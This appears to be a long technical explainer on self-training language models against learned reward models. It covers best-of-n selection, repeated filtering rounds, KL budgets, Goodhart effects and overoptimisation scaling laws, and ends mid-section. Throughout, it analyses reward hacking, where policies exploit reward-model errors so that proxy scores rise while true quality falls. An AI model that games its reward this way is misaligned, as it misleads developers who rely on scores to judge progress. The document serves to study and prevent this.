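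If the starting model produces good answers too rarely, developers can get them from elsewhere. They usually fine-tune the model on good examples first, and *Rufus-Air* reports that this stage gave the later ones enough early successes to build on. They can also sample answers from a stronger model, though this is no longer self-training. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a different model, GLM-5, generated several candidate answers per prompt, and a reward model chose the best.

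### Coverage and reward-model error

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reward model recognises a good answer when one appears. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens when it sometimes doesn't, combining two quantities that are each defined for a single prompt.

The first is the coverage coefficient, which compares the starting policy, π_ref, with some better target policy, π*:

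C = average of π*(y) / π_ref(y), over answers y drawn from π*

A high coefficient means poor coverage. Suppose the starting policy gives good answers 1% of the time, and the target policy gives only good answers, in the same relative proportions. Each good answer is then 100 times as likely under the target policy, so C is 100. If the starting policy gave good answers 6.25% of the time, C would be 16.

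The second is the reward model's squared error:

ε² = average of (proxy reward − true quality)², over answers y drawn from π_ref

This average runs over the starting policy's answers, so mistakes on rare answers barely affect it.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing an answer, and any coefficient from 16 up to the largest that the starting policy allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the target policy's true quality by at least

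¼ × √(C × ε²)

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the squared error is 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1), the shortfall is at least 0.10 when C is 16 and 0.25 when C is 100. So even if a reward model looks accurate on ordinary answers, the shortfall can be a quarter of the quality scale when good answers are rare. Halving the typical error halves the bound, and so does making good answers four times as common.

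More samples can't remove this shortfall, because they add no information about quality. For example, two unusual kinds of answer, A and B, might each have probability 1%. The reward model gives both a score of 0.5 and correctly gives everything else 0. Either A is perfect and B is worthless, or the reverse. The squared error is only 0.005 in both cases and the scores are identical, so a developer who draws a million answers still can't tell which case is true. Any rule for choosing between A and B will be wrong at least half the time in one of the cases, a shortfall of at least 0.5. Only new evidence about quality, such as people's judgements of A and B, would help.

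Huang and colleagues wrote about choosing answers for users, but fine-tuning on the chosen answers adds no new evidence about their quality either. The same limit should therefore apply to self-training with a fixed reward model, except for what the policy learns from other prompts.

The bound describes a worst case, and real errors may be less harmful. A reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere does much less damage than one with the same average error concentrated on a few rare answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting a particular run's result. It does show that the two conditions for ReST are linked, because how accurate the reward model needs to be depends on how rare the good answers are.

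### Why more samples can make the result worse

Best-of-n has a further problem, since its result can deteriorate as n grows. Suppose that good answers have probability 1%, true quality 0.9 and an accurate score of 0.9. Another kind of answer has probability 0.1% and is worthless, but the reward model gives it 1.0. All other answers are worthless and score 0. The squared error is just 0.001. Best-of-n then returns:

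| n | Good answer | Overrated answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| 240 | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 4,096 | 2% | 98% | 0% |

At first, extra samples mainly make it more likely that there is a good answer to choose. Past about 240 samples, a good answer is nearly always present, and sampling more mainly increases the chance of drawing the overrated answer, which the reward model scores highest whenever it appears.

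Huang and colleagues' upper limit on the shortfall of best-of-n has the same two parts. One shrinks roughly as C/n, and the other grows as √(n × ε²). They also prove that in some cases best-of-n loses about as much as the second part. The best n balances the two parts, but it depends on C and ε², which developers rarely know and which vary from prompt to prompt. Even with the best n, this upper limit is generally larger than the unavoidable shortfall. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is the cube root of C × ε² instead of the square root, or about 0.22 instead of 0.10 when C × ε² is 0.01.

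Repeated training can reach the dangerous range quickly. If fine-tuning made the policy reproduce the selected answers exactly, two rounds of best-of-64 would have the same effect as one round of best-of-4,096, because the second round would pick the best of 64 answers that were each already the best of 64. The two rounds would need only 128 samples per prompt. With an accurate reward model, they could make a one-in-a-thousand answer routine, which is a large part of self-training's appeal. In the example above, however, they would leave a policy that gives the worthless, overrated answer 98% of the time. Real fine-tuning copies less faithfully, so the change would probably be slower.

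Huang and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β)

The developer chooses β, which sets the degree of caution. The algorithm draws a batch of answers and uses their scores to calculate λ, the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one last draw from the starting policy.

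Best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest score, so a larger n makes a rare top-scoring answer more likely to be picked. Here, β limits how many times more likely an answer can become, however many answers the algorithm draws. In the example, a β of 0.005 gives a cutoff of about 0.45. Good answers become 89 times as likely, and overrated ones 109 times. Since overrated answers started at 0.1%, they end up at 11%, and good answers at 89%. Once there are enough samples for the procedure to work properly, drawing more doesn't change those figures.

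The results depend heavily on β. At 0.05, the algorithm would be too cautious and return one of the other worthless answers 79% of the time. At 0.0001, it would return only overrated ones. Huang and colleagues prove that with β near √(ε²/C), the shortfall is within a constant factor of the unavoidable one. In practice, the developer has to find a suitable β by trial, which requires some evidence of the answers' true quality.

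They tested the algorithm on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers are known. These are the results for the model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as percentage changes in accuracy relative to the unaided model:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
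| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. The pessimistic algorithm avoided this loss but barely improved on the first answer. With the two strongest reward models, the methods performed about equally well. Improving the reward model helped far more than improving the selection rule. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used the best β for each task but kept n at 8,192. They tested only the selected answers, so it is unknown whether a policy trained on those answers would keep the benefit.

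### What repeated rounds do to the policy

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens over many rounds. Their motivating case was image generators trained on web pictures that users had picked from several generated options, but the mathematics also covers text. In each round, the model produces K candidates. A chooser picks one with probability proportional to e^score, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns the distribution of the picks.

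When K is very large, a round has a simple effect on each answer:

new probability = old probability × e^score / (average of e^score)

After t rounds, the original probability has been multiplied by e^(t × score), apart from the constant that makes everything add up to 1. The same formula solves a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

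The solution to KL-regularised training multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), again up to a constant, where β is the strength of the KL penalty (not Huang and colleagues' β). So t rounds of picking and retraining give the same policy as KL-regularised training with β = 1/t, without applying a penalty. One round corresponds to β = 1, and ten rounds to β = 0.1.

A kind of answer that starts at 1% of outputs and scores one point more than everything else reaches 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. The number of rounds therefore controls how hard the developers optimise, and stopping early is a form of caution. This fits the human ratings of ReST, which were best after a single Grow step. *Rufus-Air* describes a similar precaution. Its developers put training against a learned reward model last, to shorten the time the policy spends optimising a score it could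 exploit.

With K candidates, one round can multiply an answer's probability by at most K, so a small K also limits how much the policy can change. The equivalence with a KL penalty is only a guide to how ReST and RAFT behave, because their filters are stricter than a random choice weighted by score, and real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce a distribution exactly.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that, in the large-K case, each round raises the average of e^score by the variance of e^score divided by its current average. If e^score is 1 for half the answers and 3 for the other half, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so one round raises the average to 2.5. If e^score is 2 for every answer, the average is also 2, but the variance is 0 and the round changes nothing. A reward model that gives every answer nearly the same score therefore produces little improvement.

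*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a system that predicts what users will want next. Its developers sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. This helped less on datasets where the five scores were closer together. Simply discarding unhelpful reasoning did little, because at most 3.2% of cases had no helpful candidate.

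### Losing variety, and keeping it

Each round reduces the variance that drives the improvement. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a model is trained only on its own selected outputs, the variance of e^score falls to zero and the model converges on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could produce. Answers tied for the top score keep their relative proportions, while the probability of every other answer goes to zero.

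That may be harmless for a sum with one right answer. It matters more for conversation, where people want different things, and it also makes mistakes harder to undo. If the developers later find that the reward model undervalued some kind of answer, the policy may no longer produce enough of those answers for a corrected filter to select. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that best-of-n always samples from the starting model, whereas training samples from a policy whose coverage keeps changing. Good coverage at the start may therefore not last.

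Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated the loss of variety with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500 based on a score. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an aeroplane, the output became almost all aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then used the classifier's confidence in the most likely class for each image. This score wasn't meant to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more unequal each round. A developer could easily miss a similar bias in a language reward model, because the average score rises steadily as the bias grows.

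Mixing in reference data, meaning real examples or samples from the original model, counteracts the drift. With two parts real images to one part selected images, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a bound on the KL divergence from the reference data, but only if the selected share of the training mixture is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. The share must therefore be below 25% with four candidates and below 1.6% with 64. ReST's mixture was far above this threshold, with human translations making up perhaps 1% of the pool. ReST may still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

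The theory so far treats people's preferences as fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them change in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, people gradually come to prefer whatever the generator produces most. In each round, selection shifts the generator towards current preferences, and then preferences shift towards the generator's new output.

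Without reference data, a small early advantage can decide the outcome. Wei and colleagues prove that any item can win if it starts far enough ahead, with the generator producing little else and people preferring it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a simulated initial preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With an initial preference for cats, cats dominated instead. When real images made up 90% of each training batch, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

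The proof that enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome requires far more of that data than the experiment needed. At the selection strength the researchers used, their formula guarantees stability only if fewer than about one training example in ten billion is synthetic, whereas the experiment was stable at one in ten. They describe the formula's constants as worst-case values and suggest using more synthetic data in practice. The preferences were also simulated, so the results show what would happen if people adapted in this way, but not how fast they actually do.

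The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted four of the ten classes to each keep at least 8% of the output. When an evenly balanced reference set made up half of each batch, those classes ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. A set weighted towards them brought them to 8.4% to 11.3% with only a third of the batch.

Drifting preferences would not affect a language model while its developers train it against a frozen reward model. They would affect training when the developers collect new comparisons from people who have been using the model, which is also the obvious way to update an outdated reward model. If those people have grown used to the policy's habits, they may approve of the drift that the new comparisons were meant to catch.

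## How far can a model be optimised against a learned reward before quality falls?

Suppose that a policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt, and that the reward model gives its highest score to the worst kind:

| Kind of answer | Share of samples | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| Overrated | 1% | −1 | 4 |

In each round of training, the probability of every answer grows in proportion to e^score, as in the idealised selection that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. Two rounds have this effect:

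| Rounds | Good | Ordinary | Overrated | Mean score | Mean true quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.64 | 0.29 | 95% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 16% | 1.92 | 0.48 | 49% |
| 2 | 35% | 1% | 64% | 3.24 | −0.29 | 2% |

The share of good answers more than doubles in the first round, but after the second the policy is worse than it was before training. The mean score rises in both rounds, so a developer who watched only the score would think the policy was still improving.

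The last column counts pairs of two different kinds of answer. At the start, 95% of those pairs contain a good answer and an ordinary one, and the reward model ranks them correctly. It misranks every pair that contains an overrated answer, but these pairs are rare at first. After one round they make up about half of the total. The reward model doesn't change, but its accuracy falls sharply because the policy now produces different answers.

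A slightly gentler first round, with a multiplier of e^(0.79 × score), would give a quality of about 0.51, the highest this kind of reweighting can reach. In real training, researchers generally express the point where quality starts to fall as a KL divergence from the starting policy.

### What selection costs in KL divergence

The cost of a simple filter is easy to work out. If developers keep the top fraction q of answers, each surviving answer becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for every survivor, so the KL divergence is

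KL = log(1/q)

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original model is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Keeping only the top half of answers by reward therefore gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, the top tenth 2.30 and the top hundredth 4.61.

Best-of-n takes one more step. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it scores higher than 90% of the policy's answers. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank, while the best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

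KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most raise the better answer's probability from 50% to 100%, a change of log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula should therefore work for summaries and chat replies, where two samples are rarely identical, but it overstates the change when answers are a word or two long.

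By this formula, the answers RAFT selects in its first round, with 32 answers per prompt, have a KL divergence of 2.50 nats from the starting model. Keeping only the top 1/32 of all possible answers would give 3.47 nats. RAFT's figure is lower because the best of 32 is sometimes a mediocre answer from a poor batch. The divergence also grows over rounds. If the model learns to reproduce the distribution of selected answers exactly each time, two rounds of best-of-64 reach 7.32 nats, the same as one round of best-of-4,096.

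### The shape of the curve

Measuring how true quality changes along this scale takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

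In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation improves true quality at first, and β measures how quickly that benefit declines.

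The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 148 answers. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million. Hardly anyone would draw that many samples for one prompt, so the computation needed for sampling gives best-of-n some protection from its worst results. Repeated training largely lacks this protection.

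For PPO, the same steps give a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This successful prediction matters because a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many datasets after the fact.

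PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and more to overoptimise. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, since a policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, though PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher. The researchers did not fit a curve to repeated filtering and fine-tuning. A first round of ReST or RAFT resembles best-of-n, but later rounds start from an already altered policy, as PPO's updates do, so neither method's fitted constants are likely to carry over directly.

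Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that true quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the best stopping point in the rise-then-fall case the hacking threshold. If there is only one peak, a developer who can measure true quality could increase n until it starts to drop and then stop.

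The theorem is too broad because it is meant to cover any bounded measure of quality. If a one-in-a-million kind of excellent answer scored even higher than the overrated answers, quality would rise as n increased, fall once overrated answers were mostly selected, and rise again once excellent ones were. The single turning point does hold if average quality, plotted against score, turns at most once. That is plausible on average over many prompts, but results for individual prompts can be erratic. One test prompt in the gold-model experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, at −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, at 0.55.

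### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxy reward models before quality fell. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

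More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693 (log 2) per comparison. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686. Four passes over the same data only reduced it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data to beat guessing, although the researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI disagreed on that point. The 2,000 figure comes from GPT-3-era models trained on a very wide mixture of instructions, and a stronger pretrained model or a narrower task could well need fewer comparisons.

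The result for KL penalties is more surprising, because many developers rely on them as a safeguard. The researchers ran PPO with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would. At a given distance, penalised runs earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward. The result fits the equivalence between repeated selection and KL-regularised training, but the researchers warn that the finding may be sensitive to training settings.

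Collecting new comparisons partway through is different, since that changes the reward model. Suppose that developers split a PPO run covering distance d into k equal legs and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each leg contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)), and the total is

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The new term, β × d × log k, is the benefit of the fresh comparisons. It is largest when the policy has moved far from its starting point and when β is large, meaning that the reward model quickly becomes unreliable as training continues. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expected it to fail once the policy moved only a very short distance between rounds of comparisons.

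### Why quality falls

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind it, two of which bear most directly on these curves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the first, the regressional effect, with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height would suggest, though they will still tend to be better than average.

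The same thing happens when a score is true quality plus random noise. If both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, then among answers that score s points above average,

expected true quality above average = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average, and the other 2 points are noise. A developer who took the score at face value would overestimate the improvement. But a higher score would still always predict a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall as the score rises.

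The extremal effect can make quality fall when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Among people of ordinary build, extra height helps at basketball, but someone 2.6 metres tall might barely be able to run. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as the equivalent for language models. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to prefer length itself, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers after this stops being useful. They had seen policies write very long answers when short ones were needed. They expect the extremal effect to be the main reason for the falling part of their curves, and interpret the decline of β in larger reward models as growing robustness. Their experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, since they did not trace the fall to particular features of the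 answers.

Another possible cause is heavy-tailed error in the reward model, where the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for losses on financial markets. This would be more dangerous because a KL limit does nothing against it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, with no gain in true quality.

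The proof works by making a few hugely overrated answers slightly more common. If the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average error by no more than 0.55 standard deviations.

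Keeping only answers that score above a threshold, as in ReST, is vulnerable in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found that if the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold brings the average true quality of the remaining answers closer to that of the unfiltered ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality has, higher scores among the top-scoring items even go with lower true quality. With normally distributed errors, the same analysis found only a very weak effect.

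Real reward models don't seem to have tails like these. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens did too, although Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy would have to diverge from the original model by about 13 nats to produce it 1% of the time, and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. A better search might find more exploitable sequences, and the researchers examined only two reward models, both from before 2025.

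Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that there are ever better answers to find. Yet quality fell in the gold-model experiment, so they conclude that the errors there were probably not independent of quality. The three-answer example also has no extreme scores, and quality falls there because the reward model makes its largest error on the worst answers.

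Milder forms of dependence can also stop progress. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores the best and worst answers exactly but is noisy on the middling ones, whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average. The scores are right on average at every level of quality. But because the noise varies more than quality does, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers whose scores were raised by noise. As selection gets stricter, quality therefore stops improving at the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above average. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, which appears to be a slip, but the gain stops either way.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a formal theory that does not assume independence.

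These results give little support for KL limits as a safeguard. The theory guarantees a good outcome under a KL penalty when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but in that case quality wouldn't have fallen without the penalty either. When errors depend on quality, a limit helps only if the developer sets it before the point where quality starts to fall, and the proxy score doesn't show where that point is.

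### How much more preference data helps

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. The new work derives one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in true quality over the starting policy is at most

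σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first of the two terms in the minimum comes from the limit on KL divergence. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so a limit of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), even if the quality of every answer is known. Doubling this maximum requires quadrupling K.

The second term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Setting n = 2pM in the √(2 log n) limit on the best of n bell-curve draws gives the term, apart from a small correction.

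Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to this bound by taking about √(2M) answers, comparing every pair, and choosing the highest-ranked relevant answer within the KL budget. With plenty of data and a large budget, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The same holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, although the pattern may take more comparisons to become clear.

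The bound leads to the rule that the budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the available improvement unused, while a larger one allows optimisation beyond what the comparisons can support. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so under this rule n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Because p is hard to measure for a real task, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that has already worked than for choosing the first one.

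Most of the benefit comes from the early comparisons, because the ceiling on improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. If a developer goes from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, the logarithm rises from 8.0 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.83 to 3.55, so the ceiling rises by only about a quarter. The increase is larger if few of the comparisons are relevant to any one prompt. With p at 1%, for example, the full formula gives an increase of about 45%.

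To test the law, the researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. It has 70 billion parameters, making it much larger than the gold model Gao and colleagues used. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts taken from real user conversations, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 in all. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

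This table compares four possible laws for the smallest proxy, each fitted with an intercept and a slope. R² is the share of the variation that a law accounts for:

| Peak gain grows with | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a small but consistent advantage. Because the fitted lines have an intercept, the increase of a quarter is a prediction of the theoretical law, not a measured result. The practical conclusion would be much the same under either logarithmic law.

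The theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to the quality of any other, but a real reward model can learn from one comparison that, say, correct citations are good, and apply this to answers it has never seen. For real systems, the formula is therefore more a guide to the shape of the curve than a true ceiling. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, so it can't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The theory also predicts only that optimising past the limit brings no further gain, not that quality falls, because the proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. Quality falls in practice because real reward models account for uncertainty less well than this ideal proxy.

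### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods use no separate reward model, but the policy they train still contains an implicit reward, given by how much more likely it makes an answer than the starting policy did. These methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without separate scores or new samples.

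Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven KL settings each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, though the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The smallest model did worst.

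With looser KL settings, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any example twice, so overfitting through repetition can't explain the decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still rose and then fell, so the policies must have been exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

The PPO formula from the gold-model work fitted these results well, but a formula with the best-of-n shape fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the logarithm in the PPO formula. The rise and fall in quality is better supported. It suggests that the problem comes from optimising hard against a limited set of preferences, whether or not a separate model scores the answers.

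### From gold models to people

An experiment with a gold model measures how that model's scores change as another model is optimised against a proxy trained to imitate it. It can establish the general shape of the curve, and the direction in which data and model size shift it, at a scale that would be unaffordable with human judges. It can't measure the gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole sentence higher than "A sponge", the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that people's labels can also differ from their real intentions, as when they choose an answer that only looks right. The gold and proxy models may also share some mistakes. If they do, the gold score won't reflect those mistakes, and the measured decline will be too small.

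Human judges have nevertheless seen the same rise and fall, both in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which compared real and simulated judges directly. *AlpacaFarm* used preference labels from crowdworkers to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, and applied best-of-n, PPO, and expert iteration. Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on its best-of-n answers, so it closely resembles one round of RAFT. As proxy reward increased, crowdworkers preferred the outputs more often up to a point, and then less often.

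The researchers repeated the experiment with two kinds of simulated judge. The first, a pool of 13 differently prompted language models with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, reproduced the rise and fall in quality. The second, a single GPT-4 prompt, showed no overoptimisation. It rated choosing the best of 1,024 answers much higher than PPO, whereas people had preferred the PPO model. Yet it agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as another person did. A simulated judge can therefore predict people's individual choices about as well as another person and still be badly wrong about how far it is safe to optimise.

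Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. Human annotators disagreed with the majority of other annotators 35% of the time, while the GPT-4 judge disagreed with its own majority view only 10% of the time. Inconsistent labels give a worse reward model, which fails sooner. Inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, because quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the gold model was perfectly consistent. Perhaps it fell because most of the proxies were much smaller than the gold model. But the effect of inconsistency suggests that quality peaks later in experiments with noiseless gold labels than it would with the same number of human labels.

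Among the simulated labels, the more consistent ones trained a better model. Human judges compared each model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. The starting model won 44% of these comparisons. A PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, one trained on the more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 judge won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

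Expert iteration did much less well than best-of-n. With human labels throughout, choosing the best of 1,024 answers raised the win rate from 44.3% to 50.7%, but the policy fine-tuned on the reward model's choices reached only 45.7%, within the margin of error of no improvement. A self-trained policy can therefore fall well short of the peak that best-of-n reaches with the same reward model.

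## How can one tell whether a reward model is robust enough?

A developer has to judge a reward model before training, when the answers that training will make common may still be rare. No test fully removes this difficulty, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, describes as a shift in distribution. "Robust" can refer to at least four properties, each with its own test:

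| Property | Usual test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of ordinary answers | Accuracy on a benchmark of labelled answers, mostly from other models | Errors on the answers that this particular policy writes |
| Correct ranking of the policy's own answers | Accuracy on fresh samples from the policy | Errors on answers that are still rare |
| Stable scores when the wording or format changes but the meaning doesn't | Loss of accuracy after altering the test items | Biases that survive rewording, such as extra points for flattery |
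| No large overestimates among top-scoring answers | True quality of the highest-scoring answers | Faults too rare to turn up in the test |

### Accuracy on ordinary answers

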